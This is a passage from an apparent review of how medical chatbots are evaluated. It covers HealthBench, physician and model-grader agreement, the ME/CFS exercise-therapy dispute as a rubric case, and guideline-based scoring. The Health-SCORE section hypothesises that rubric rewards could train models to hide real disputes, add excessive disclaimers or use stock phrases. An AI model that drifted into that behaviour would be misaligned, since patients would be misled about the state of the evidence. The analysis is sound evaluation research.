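o3 improved on the older GPT-4o's raw score of 32.0 on the original HealthBench, but scores have hardly changed since. This may be partly because newer models write less. OpenAI believes the test is close to a "noise ceiling", where differences between leading models no longer mean much, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. *InclusionMed* independently supports this view. Its researchers ran the same eight models on eight tests in 2026 and dropped HealthBench because it didn't separate the models well enough, but kept HealthBench Professional. However, HealthBench Professional leaves out the public, so it is less informative about answers to patients even though it is better at separating leading models.

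In February 2026, Ravichandran and colleagues reported a much higher HealthBench Hard score, 68%, for Synduct's assistant, which is built for medicine. They were testing their own product, and the procedure they describe doesn't adjust for answer length, so the figure isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 36.6.

Physicians' answers score lower than those of many models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, although they had unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. A busy specialist may answer a colleague in three correct and sufficient sentences and still miss most of the points on a rubric that lists everything a full answer could contain. The physicians' score therefore does not mean that their answers were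 mostly incorrect.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians whose feedback informs how ChatGPT responds and also becomes criteria for evaluating it. They had reviewed over 700,000 example replies by June 2026. The network closely resembles the group that wrote HealthBench, so a high score may partly reflect how well a model has learned these physicians' preferences. Learning those preferences is a sensible aim for a product, but it makes their agreement with the model weaker evidence than agreement from physicians who had no part in developing it.

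### How OpenAI checked the model grader

GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each rubric criterion, and those decisions determine the score, so OpenAI compared them with physicians' judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the physician data as 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgments.

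Macro F1 measures agreement on yes-or-no decisions while giving equal weight to both answers. That matters here because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. These invented figures for 100 judgments have the same share and also produce a macro F1 of 0.709:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 68 | 9 | 77 |
| Physician: not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

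The F1 for one answer is twice the number of judgments on which both chose it, divided by the number of times the physician chose it plus the number of times the grader did. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two:

F1 for "met" = 2 × 68 / (77 + 79) = 0.872

F1 for "not met" = 2 × 12 / (23 + 21) = 0.545

macro F1 = (0.872 + 0.545) / 2 = 0.709

Raw agreement in this example is 80%, which sounds better, but a grader that marked every criterion as met would reach 77%. That grader's macro F1 would be only 0.435, because it would score zero on "not met". Despite its respectable score, the grader in the example marks as met 11 of the 23 criteria that the physician marked as not met. When one of these criteria carries positive points, the reply gets credit it didn't earn.

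The Decoder reported at HealthBench's launch that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 reflects disagreement among physicians more than any weakness in the grader, since no grader can agree with two physicians who give opposite verdicts.

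A rough calculation suggests that this is only partly true. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench's data, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. If two physicians judged every case, a grader that matched them whenever they agreed would have a macro F1 between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it decided the split cases. Two physicians compared with each other would have about 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore did about as well as a typical physician, but it must also have contradicted some verdicts on which the physicians agreed, provided that OpenAI pooled the judgments in the same way.

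The check also covered only the 34 consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands written for single conversations, so how well GPT-4.1 applies those is unknown. Some should be easier to grade, such as whether a reply gives a dose. Others require medical knowledge to recognise a correct statement in unfamiliar words, and a grader may lack that knowledge for a rare disease.

### What physicians disagree about

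Writing down specific criteria doesn't by itself make physicians agree. Two physicians agreed on about 77.5% of cases, but with 77% of criteria marked as met, they would have agreed on about 65% by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.36. This is no better than the agreement that people with experience of health information reached using DISCERN, although the DISCERN figure is a weighted kappa on a five-point scale and isn't strictly comparable.

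Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the verdicts by its source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician, who may be strict or lenient throughout | 2.4% |
| The criterion, which may be easy or hard to meet | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Differences between individual physicians account for little of the disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, one rater can easily be harsher than another, as happened with the two doctors who rated replies about high blood pressure. Yes-or-no criteria seem to remove most of that difference. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the verdicts of seven unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

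The 81.8% includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians. If one reply tells a patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't, both physicians may mark each reply correctly, and neither the physician nor the criterion explains why the verdicts differ. The published figures allow an estimate of each part. With 77% of verdicts "met", the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. Disagreement between two physicians judging the same case contributes half the rate of split cases, or about 0.113. That is a little over 60% of the total, including the 2.4% that comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Roughly a fifth of the total therefore comes from differences between replies on which the physicians agreed.

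The remaining disagreement among physicians is hard to predict. They split more often over borderline replies than over clearly good or bad ones. They also disagreed slightly more on criteria that call for a value judgment, such as whether something is "appropriate", but this explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty and reply length made little difference. No physician was asked to judge the same case twice, so some of the splits may come from physicians who would have judged the case differently on another day.

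### Missing information and uncertain medicine

One of the results bears directly on sparse questions. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the graders split in each group:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the conversation | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine itself uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
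| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of physicians disagreeing. If someone asks about a rash without giving their age, how long they have had it or what drugs they take, one physician may accept a general reply while another insists on questions first. Medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, and a large effect is unlikely because its 95% confidence interval corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 11% to 16%. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that a test's designers could reduce disagreement by filling gaps in the conversations. This might help only a little, since the labels explain about 3% of the variation, and it would make the test less realistic because patients do leave things out and a good chatbot has to notice.

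How often physicians agree depends on what they have to judge, so the closeness of 13.4% and 13.2% may not show that they agree just as well when medicine has no settled answer. The average split rate across the three groups is 19.2%, exactly the rate Borgohain and Mariathas report for the hedging theme, so these cases probably come from that theme. If so, many of the verdicts were about how a reply handled uncertainty.

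Physicians can agree on whether a reply expresses uncertainty without agreeing on the medicine. Suppose a reply about lingering Lyme symptoms says the value of further antibiotics is disputed. Doctors from the two opposed medical societies could both confirm that it expresses uncertainty, but they would probably disagree about a criterion that rewards advice against the drugs. A low rate of disagreement about the expression of uncertainty is therefore no evidence of how they would judge that advice.

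Another limit is that 94.1% of cases had only two graders. If 30% of physicians disagreed with the rest on a question, two chosen at random would still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). This doesn't bias the average over thousands of cases, but it makes two graders' agreement on a single contested question weak evidence that the profession agrees. Graders can also agree because they share the same mistake.

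HealthBench's conversations were not chosen because they concerned rare diseases or public disputes. Borgohain and Mariathas used a language model to sort them by specialty, and about 41% fell under family or internal medicine. "Uncertain medicine" could include whether ordinary back pain will clear up within a month, which no physician can know and few would argue about. The contrast therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that physicians can judge how a reply handles everyday medical uncertainty about as consistently as they judge replies to questions without uncertainty. A test of contested questions would need criteria about the substance of the dispute as well as how a reply hedges.

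### ClinConsensus

Zheng and colleagues tested physician agreement on a wider range of criteria in ClinConsensus, which has 2,500 cases from Chinese practice, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. These include general criteria on communication and safety and specific ones, such as a drug dose or a laboratory threshold. Each criterion counts the same, so a dangerous omission lowers the score no more than a minor one.

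Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, judged replies from 11 models to 250 of the cases, producing 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models.

That mean is higher than HealthBench's figures, probably mostly because the mix of verdicts differs. Macro F1, like kappa, is higher for the same raw agreement when the two verdicts are about equally common. The two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met, against 77% in HealthBench. With the two groups' shares, a macro F1 of 0.772 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%, practically the same as in HealthBench. Although the two tests use different languages, physicians and criteria, physicians in both give opposite verdicts on nearly a quarter of the criteria.

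The differences in agreement between models are harder to interpret. Agreement was highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and lowest for Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues link low agreement to plausible replies that leave important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This fits the disagreement over borderline replies in HealthBench. But the number of physicians also varied by model. In the smaller group, 21 to 31 people judged each of the four models with the highest agreement, while 4 to 12 judged each of the other seven. So the differences may come from how Zheng and colleagues assigned the work as well as from the replies.

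They also compared model graders with both groups of physicians:

| Model grader | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' verdicts | 0.826 |

The trained grader agreed with the physicians more closely than the two groups agreed with each other. This is possible because a model trained on many people's verdicts can learn what they have in common and ignore individual quirks. Closer agreement doesn't make the grader a better judge of medicine than the physicians, because it learned only from their verdicts.

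GPT-5.1, the main grader in ClinConsensus, marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked more than half of the same criteria as met. Changing the grader can therefore move a score by 14 to 17 points even when the replies stay the same, so a published rubric score means little without the grader's name. Rankings changed less, with GPT-5.1 and the trained grader agreeing on four of the top five models.

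Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to write answers to 285 of the cases and had other physicians score them. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Physicians evidently include far more in a rubric than their colleagues do in an answer, which helps explain why physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional.

A stricter score gives nothing to a reply that meets nine or fewer criteria. Each criterion after that adds the same amount, up to 100% for all 30. A reply that meets 20 criteria therefore gets 11/21, or 52%, instead of the 67% it would get for the share of criteria met. GPT-5.2 had the highest score of the 11 models, all from early 2026 or before. It met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% on the stricter scale.

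The models met 60.2% of the general criteria, which recur across many cases and cover matters such as clear communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria on the clinical content of a particular case. A simple average can hide this gap. For a question about a rare disease, a researcher would learn more from the two percentages reported separately, because a reply can earn the general points without containing anything specific to the disease.

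## What can a rubric miss when the evidence is thin or disputed?

To assign points, a rubric criterion has to treat something as correct. This is difficult for ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome), an illness of unknown cause with disabling fatigue that typically gets worse after exertion. England's official advice on one treatment reversed in 2021, although the best-known trial had reported its results ten years earlier. Rubrics written before and after the change would reward opposite answers about that treatment.

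### Exercise therapy for ME/CFS

Graded exercise therapy starts at a level of activity the patient can manage and then raises it. The theory is that inactivity has weakened the body and that fear of symptoms keeps the patient inactive. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, recommended it in 2007 along with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a talking treatment that aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

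The PACE trial tested both treatments by randomly assigning 641 British adults to specialist medical care alone, or to the same care plus graded exercise, CBT or "adaptive pacing", in which patients match their activity to the energy they have. In 2011 the investigators reported that patients in the exercise and CBT groups rated their fatigue and physical function better than the others did.

The team had changed the analysis it planned in White, Sharpe and colleagues' *Protocol for the PACE trial* (2007). Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, went back to the original definitions, using data they obtained through a freedom-of-information request:

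| Outcome at one year | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|
| Improved, published definition | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, original definition | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, published definition | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, original definition | 4% | 3% |

Patients needed a physical function score of 65 or less out of 100 to join the trial, but the published definition of recovery required a score of only 60, so a patient could get slightly worse and still meet that part of the definition. Almost all the significant benefits were in patients' own ratings. The exercise group walked about 30 metres farther in six minutes than the group given medical care alone, but was no fitter on a step test. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the exercise group's manual described its treatment as one of the most effective known. Wilshire and colleagues argue that patients' optimism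 when rating themselves could explain the benefit.

Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, defend the trial they helped to run. They say they made the changes on statistical advice and with the approval of the trial's oversight committees, before they analysed the data. Patients in the pacing group had as much time with their therapist as those in the exercise group and found their treatment about as credible, yet did worse, which is hard to explain if hope alone produced the ratings. Sharpe and colleagues add that other trials have found similar benefits.

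The two sides also have a statistical disagreement that a rater can't settle by checking facts. Making several comparisons raises the chance that one of them looks significant by luck, so researchers often divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. On the original definition of improvement, the p-values were 0.010 for exercise and 0.015 for CBT. Wilshire and colleagues divide by six, the number of comparisons in the protocol, so neither result meets the threshold of 0.008. Sharpe and colleagues think two is the right number, which gives a threshold of 0.025 that both results meet.

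In October 2021, NICE reversed its advice and told clinicians not to offer any programme with fixed increases in activity, such as graded exercise therapy. According to the ME Association's *Incorporating physical activity and exercise*, patients who want to do more can still follow a specialist programme that starts below their usual level and adjusts flexibly up or down. SPS's *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, a commentary for the health service, notes that the guideline found the evidence on treatments mixed and inconclusive.

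Several specialists objected. Disability Talk's *CHRONIC FATIGUE GUIDELINES SCRAP ME EXERCISE THERAPY ADVICE* (2021) reports that Peter White, who led PACE, worried that patients would have to learn to live with the illness instead of getting help to recover. Alastair Miller, an infectious disease physician, told The Independent that NICE had misdescribed the therapy, because most clinics already tailored the increases in exercise to each patient. *The Lancet* published an article subtitled "more ideology than science", and *The Updated NICE Guidance Exposed the Serious Flaws* defends NICE in reply. White and others later listed eight supposed anomalies in NICE's review of the evidence. *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* responds to them and argues, against Miller's view, that the trial's own manual prescribed fixed increases.

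In 2023 IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, also interpreted PACE differently from NICE. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes IQWiG's finding once as a short-term benefit from CBT and elsewhere as a low-certainty benefit from structured activity. The conflict over CBT is therefore the safer example of two official bodies disagreeing. Chen still treats NICE's 2021 guideline as current, so the objections have not restored graded exercise therapy in England.

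### One answer under two rubrics

Suppose that a patient with ME/CFS asks whether graded exercise therapy would help, and a chatbot replies:

> Graded exercise therapy can help. A therapist works out how much activity you can manage, and you then add a fixed amount every week or two. In a British trial of 641 people, more patients improved with it than with medical care alone. Cognitive behavioural therapy is another option. Everyone is different, so it's best to talk to your doctor before you start.

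The two rubrics below are invented, but their clinical content follows NICE's advice before and after 2021. Both use the same point values, so any difference in score comes from the change in guidance.

| Guidance | Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | Recommends graded exercise therapy | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| | Describes a manageable start and gradual increases | +5 | Yes | 5 |
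| | Mentions CBT as an option | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| | Tells the patient to rest and avoid exercise | −6 | No | 0 |
| | **Score** | | | **17 / 17 = 100%** |
| After 2021 | Advises against graded exercise therapy | +8 | No | 0 |
| | Explains how to stay within one's energy limits | +5 | No | 0 |
| | Leaves any exercise programme to an ME/CFS specialist team | +4 | No | 0 |
| | Recommends fixed increases in activity | −6 | Yes | −6 |
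| | **Score** | | | **−6 / 17 = −35%** |

### Opinion recorded as fact

The same answer gets a perfect score under one rubric and a negative score under another, though neither its wording nor the trial it describes has changed. The rubrics' writer caused this by not attributing the recommendation to NICE. Anyone can check the statement "NICE advises against graded exercise therapy", but the criterion "Advises against graded exercise therapy" makes that recommendation a standard of correctness, and a model grader can't tell from it that some specialists object.

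There are good reasons to write criteria this way. Patients want to know what to do, and NICE's committee examined far more evidence than a physician could while writing a rubric. If the new guideline is right, the second rubric protects patients from harmful advice, and a less strict one wouldn't. But the score on that rubric measures agreement with NICE's 2021 guideline, so a researcher who reports it as accuracy is assuming that the disputed guideline is right.

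Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, use HealthBench data to show that agreement among graders can't fix this. They took 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 3,380 of them, or 66%. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the other cases, it was 66% accurate and the physicians about 88%. If it was right every time, the physicians were 78.5% accurate. The same agreement figures fit both scenarios. The truth probably lies between these extremes, but the data contain nothing besides the graders' opinions that could narrow the range.

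### True claims that nobody listed

A rubric gives points only for what its writers thought of. Suppose the chatbot had replied that a large trial reported a benefit from graded exercise, that other researchers dispute the result, and that some patients say the therapy made them worse. All of this was true in 2019 and still is. Yet the reply would meet none of the eight criteria, so it would score 0% on both rubrics, while the confident recommendation scores 100% on the first.

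Claims that a rubric doesn't list can matter most when a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart disease whose legs were swollen as a side effect of the drug diltiazem. The furosemide she was taking for the swelling was making her potassium deficiency worse. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that relies on guidelines, recommended more furosemide. A rubric drawn from the same guidelines would probably give no points for tracing the swelling to diltiazem, and might give some for increasing the furosemide. Kaul and Khurshid chose this single case to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

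No rubric writer can list every true and useful statement about a disease. A criterion such as "makes another correct and relevant point" would credit points that aren't listed, but the grader would have to know the field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Google researchers (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) similarly give their top mark to a treatment plan that either matches the recommendation or differs from it but is clinically appropriate. This works well when the choice is between two similar drugs. On graded exercise, the grader would have to decide whether the alternative is appropriate, which is the question in dispute.

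### Cautions that name no uncertainty

The reply about exercise ends by saying that everyone is different and that the patient should talk to a doctor. If either rubric had a yes-or-no criterion worth five points for acknowledging uncertainty, a lenient grader could give that sentence all five. A reply that said "The benefit showed up mostly in patients' own ratings, and researchers disagree about whether it was real" would score no higher on that criterion, although only this second sentence tells the patient anything about ME/CFS.

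When criteria are general, advice to see a doctor is especially likely to be counted as a description of the evidence. One criterion in a set derived from HealthBench requires only that the reply "suggests consulting healthcare provider". The advice itself is often right. Under the ME/CFS guideline, for example, a specialist team should oversee any exercise programme.

Rubric writers can name the uncertainty in the criterion itself. Chen did this in a test of 1,200 questions about ME/CFS. For one question about CBT, a full answer names both NICE and IQWiG and explains why they drew different conclusions from the same trial. On questions about conflicts between guidelines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered an average of 90.4% of the expected points, GPT-5.5 89.4% and Grok-4.20 87.6%. ARCagent, which Chen built on Grok with a list of known conflicts, reached 92.5%, but Chen also designed the test.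 These averages don't show how many answers named the conflict.

Specific criteria can also be wrong, so a criterion that requires an answer to report a disagreement needs as much checking as one that states a fact. When asked whether graded exercise therapy was still recommended, Grok-4.20 answered no and cited NICE's guideline and American advice. Chen marks the answer as failing to mention a conflict, and elsewhere incorrectly describes it as treating the therapy as established. Whether Grok omitted anything depends on whether IQWiG found a benefit from activity or only from CBT, and Chen describes that finding inconsistently.

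### Sources that share one trial

Many criteria give a reply credit for citing evidence, but few depend on whether the citations are independent. A reply about graded exercise could cite PACE's main results, its paper on recovery and its long-term follow-up, which all describe the same 641 patients. The critics' reanalysis uses those patients too, so citing it adds a second interpretation of the same experiment. Some of the sources also share researchers. Trudie Chalder, a PACE investigator, co-wrote one of three systematic reviews that White and others cited against NICE.

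Sharpe and colleagues can fairly answer that their case doesn't depend on PACE alone, since they list other trials with similar results. A good criterion would credit trials by separate teams but not further papers on the same patients. The criterion's writer would have to give the grader a list of papers that share data, because the reply alone seldom shows this. That is feasible for one disease but much harder for 5,000 conversations on every subject. Such a criterion also wouldn't meet the critics' main objection, which is that separate trials could share the same bias if they all rely on patients' own ratings.

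### Panels with a missing specialist or side

Even a panel as large as HealthBench's 262 physicians can lack anyone who treats a given rare disease. If one physician in 2,000 specialises in it and OpenAI had recruited at random, the chance of having at least one specialist would be about 12%, and that person would also have to receive the relevant conversation. Physicians without this experience would probably write criteria from general knowledge or look up a guideline. If neither covers the disease, their criteria might address clear language and referral but contain little about the disease itself.

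A reviewer's nationality matters as well as their specialty. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), which checked HealthBench's conversations for use in Japan, notes that a criterion may require an American or Russian hotline number for someone with suicidal thoughts. A Japanese reply with the right local number would fail it. Someone from Japan who read the criterion could easily correct it, but few people elsewhere would notice the problem.

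When a disease is disputed, a panel may have plenty of specialists who all come from one side. PACE's investigators and its critics could each form a panel whose members agree almost completely on a rubric about exercise, yet the same reply could pass one rubric and fail the other. A panel can include both sides, as DISCERN's did, with members from Sharpe's field and from the patient charity Action for ME. PACE had the charity's chief executive on its management committee, partly to win patients' confidence in the findings (*The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*), but this didn't prevent the dispute.

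Rubric writers don't need the two sides to agree, however. They can keep the criteria that both sides accept, such as a warning that exertion may worsen symptoms, and label each of the others with the group that supports it. The reply above would then get two scores on the disputed criteria, one for each side. The hard part is deciding who counts as an informed party, since the same procedure could give opponents of vaccination their own rubric.

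### Criteria that go out of date

NICE's two guidelines on ME/CFS were published 14 years apart, but other advice changes much faster. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The collection has 354 American topics. In those nine months, the publisher revised 283 of them and changed the clinical advice in 140, about 40% of the 354. By September, a rubric based on the December edition could have been penalising correct answers on any of those 140 topics.

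The researchers wrote 630 test cases about advice that changed between the old and new editions. Without either edition in the prompt, seven Gemini models followed the new recommendations in 70.9% of cases on average. Giving them the new edition raised this average by 15 percentage points, while giving them the old one lowered every model's score. A rubric based on the old edition would have ranked these conditions quite differently, because it would have rewarded models for following the old advice.

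Dating each criterion and withdrawing it when its source changes would deal with much of this. But a new guideline isn't always better, and objectors to NICE's 2021 guideline believe it made patients' care worse. Changing the criteria also means that scores from different years can't be compared, unless researchers keep the old replies and score them again, as with the two rubrics above.

### Scoring by guideline instead of by opinion

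In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion instead of stronger evidence, which risks turning regional habits and individual physicians' quirks into the standard. They think this is particularly harmful for poorer countries, where neglected tropical diseases matter more and local guidelines differ. To address several of these failures, they would link each criterion to a version-controlled guideline with GRADE ratings, give more weight to criteria with better evidence, and override the guideline when the context requires it.

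This was a proposal, and its Kenyan authors ran no evaluation, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Others have since built parts of it. *GAPS* (2025) also criticises HealthBench for not formally tying its criteria to the strength of the evidence, and generates its own criteria from guidelines using GRADE. Bergamaschi and colleagues worked at the largest scale, using software to turn 436 BMJ Best Practice articles into more than 4,500 patient cases with grading criteria. Their model grader gave exactly the same mark as physicians on 89% of 200 treatment plans, but the researchers had tuned it on those plans, so agreement may be lower on new ones.

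The remedy may change the content of rubrics less than its supporters expect. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional and found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions already matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. Physicians who write criteria apparently rely heavily on guidelines, or at least agree with them. But the criteria don't record which guideline they match, which edition, or how good the evidence was. With that record, a reader could see that a criterion on graded exercise came from 2007.

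Basing a rubric on a reference such as BMJ Best Practice would help least with diseases that have no guideline. BMJ Best Practice fills gaps in the evidence with expert opinion, so the rubric would still rest on opinion there, even though it cites a reference. For exercise in spinal muscular atrophy, a researcher outside the Netherlands could use the Dutch guideline for physiotherapists. Many rarer diseases have no guideline in any country, so researchers must either ask experts or leave the question out.

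The effect of weighting by evidence depends on whether the test weights individual criteria or whole questions. Suppose the weight is 1 for high-certainty evidence and 0.25 for very low. If the test weights criteria, and all the criteria on graded exercise have very low certainty, the weights cancel out because they shrink the points earned and the points available equally. The reply above would still score −35%. If the test weights whole questions, a model that answered every high-certainty question perfectly and got nothing on an equal number of very uncertain ones would score 80% instead of 50%. A high score could then hide the failures that matter for rare and disputed conditions.

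Rival guidelines cause a different problem, because version control shows which edition of a guideline is newest but not which organisation's guideline to use. If a rubric always followed the latest document, IQWiG's 2023 report would replace NICE's 2021 guideline on CBT. A rubric could instead follow the guideline of the patient's own country. Bergamaschi and colleagues did this with 731 pairs of cases, and Gemini models scored 11 points higher on average on the American version than on the international one. Using the local guideline makes sense for drug names, referral routes and available treatments. It makes less sense for whether a therapy works, since a German patient's body doesn't respond to CBT differently from an English patient's.

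Mutisya and colleagues' override could handle such cases, but somebody has to decide when to use it, and for ME/CFS that person would be choosing between the same experts. Graders can avoid that choice if the criterion is whether the reply names both bodies and gives their dates and reasons. The guidelines are conclusive evidence of what each organisation recommends, and the rubric doesn't have to treat either recommendation as true.

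### Rubrics as training rewards

A faulty criterion in a test gives a misleading score. The same criterion can do more damage in training, where developers use scores to change how a model answers. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, describe one such method. They grouped similar HealthBench criteria on tasks such as writing clinical notes, and condensed them into 29 general ones. For each training question, a language model picks the criteria that seem relevant, about 11 or 12 on average. The model in training writes eight answers, and another language model judges them:

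reward = (helpful criteria met − harmful criteria met) / number of criteria chosen

Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The method drops the point values HealthBench gives each criterion, so a dangerous error and a minor lapse count equally.

Training with Health-SCORE worked by the measures Yang and colleagues chose. They judged the results using physicians' original criteria for conversations outside the training set. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.345 on HealthBench's data tasks with Health-SCORE and 0.278 with a single instruction to be helpful. Training with Health-SCORE also gave the best results of the methods compared on a separate Chinese test, whose criteria other people had written for other purposes. This makes it unlikely that the models had only learned to score well on one rubric.

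One example shows a model learning to follow a criterion. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, turned a short description of a child's ear infection into a clinical note and added examination findings that nobody had reported. One of the 29 criteria forbids invented clinical information. After training, the model wrote a shorter note without the invented findings, and its score rose from −0.25 to 0.82.

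Training can make rewarded behaviour more common, but it doesn't encourage behaviour that the rubric leaves unrewarded. Suppose eight answers about graded exercise all follow the current guideline and suggest seeing a doctor, and four also explain that researchers dispute the trial behind the therapy. If no criterion covers the dispute, all eight get the same reward, so the reward does not favour the four fuller answers.

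Answers that mention a dispute could even score lower than answers that leave it out. One of the harmful criteria reads "Includes unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice". Its writers presumably meant self-contradictory replies, but a literal judge might apply it to an answer that reports opposite advice from two official bodies. Suppose the judge uses this criterion and three helpful ones, and every answer meets the three. Answers that leave out the dispute would get 3/4, or 0.75, and those that mention it would get (3 − 1)/4, or 0.50. The second group falls below the average of 0.625, so training would push the model away from mentioning the dispute. Repeated over many disputed questions, this could teach the model to present one side confidently.

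Yang and colleagues did not observe this, but they raise related risks as possibilities, including stock phrases, excessive disclaimers and neglect of clinically important matters that no criterion measures. Padding seems less of a concern, since answers averaged 364 tokens (word fragments) after training with Health-SCORE, compared with 683 from the original model. As they acknowledge, short answers can still contain stock phrases. They also repeated one evaluation with o3 as the judge instead of GPT-4.1 and got nearly the same results, but both judges used the same criteria, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a missing one.

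A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, but include a criterion about naming real disputes for only one copy. They could then ask both copies about ME/CFS and other diseases absent from the training questions, and have specialists from each side check whether the answers described the disagreement correctly. The test should also include settled questions, because a model rewarded for mentioning disputes might start to invent them.

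## Which tests show whether an answer reflects the state of the evidence?

When nobody knows whether a treatment works, as with exercise in spinal muscular atrophy, a researcher can still score a chatbot's account of which studies exist, what they found, where their findings conflict and what nobody has examined. People who disagree about a treatment can often agree on whether such statements are accurate. The PACE investigators and their critics would score "graded exercise helps" differently, but both would accept that researchers dispute the trial's results.

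When an answer is judged against the state of the evidence, an unsupported promise of benefit is an error even if the treatment later proves helpful. An answer is correct only as of a particular date, because one new trial can make an accurate account of the research false. Grading still requires some judgement, since careful reviewers may disagree about whether small trials contradict each other or merely studied different patients.

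### Answer keys that allow "uncertain"

Systematic reviews provide a ready-made answer key for these tests. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. They gave 24 models the studies behind each finding and five possible answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means studies exist but don't settle the question, and "insufficient data" means no study allows an analysis.

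The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of questions in May 2025. The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", often choosing a firmer answer, and did better as the certainty of the evidence rose. Prompting them to grade the evidence didn't change this pattern.

DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and on 41% when none did. Part of that gap comes from the method, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed. If the model had already reached the right answer from every study separately, it was likely to reach it from the whole set too.

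### Four states of evidence

A much larger test appeared in November 2026. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, collected 3,602 questions, each with a fixed set of two to four abstracts (the summaries at the head of research papers). They sorted the questions into four states:

| Evidence state | Questions | What the abstracts contain | What the benchmark requires of an answer |
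|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | Findings that agree or complement one another | Combine them |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | Opposed findings that study conditions explain, such as different cell types | Give the finding for the conditions in the question |
| Substantive conflict | 780 | Opposed findings that nothing in the abstracts reconciles | Choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings |
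| Insufficient evidence | 481 | Nothing that establishes the relationship in question | Say so and name the gap |

Many of the questions come from laboratory biology, such as how a heart hormone affects a kidney enzyme. Only 578 questions pair a drug with a disease.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues had two reviewers check 5,000 candidate questions, and kept those that both reviewers and then a language model approved. They kept about 96% of the compatible candidates but only 52% of the substantive conflicts. The reviewers also kept a conflict only if one conclusion was clearly better supported. The process was therefore most likely to remove disputes like the one over lingering Lyme symptoms, where informed people can't agree which side has the stronger evidence.

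The benchmark separately measures whether a model names the evidence state, handles the evidence as that state requires, and reaches the same conclusion as the reviewers. On average, the eight models correctly named 81% of compatible sets, 77% of insufficient ones, 51% of substantive conflicts and 48% of apparent conflicts. They mistook 35% of substantive conflicts for apparent ones. A patient would then read that the studies disagree because they looked at different things, when nobody knows why they disagree.

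For the other two measures, the strongest models passed roughly 85% to 95% of the time where studies agreed. The table shows the results when the models also received the correct state and the rule for handling it:

| Model | Compatible: handling | Substantive conflict: handling | Substantive conflict: same conclusion as reviewers | Insufficient: handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
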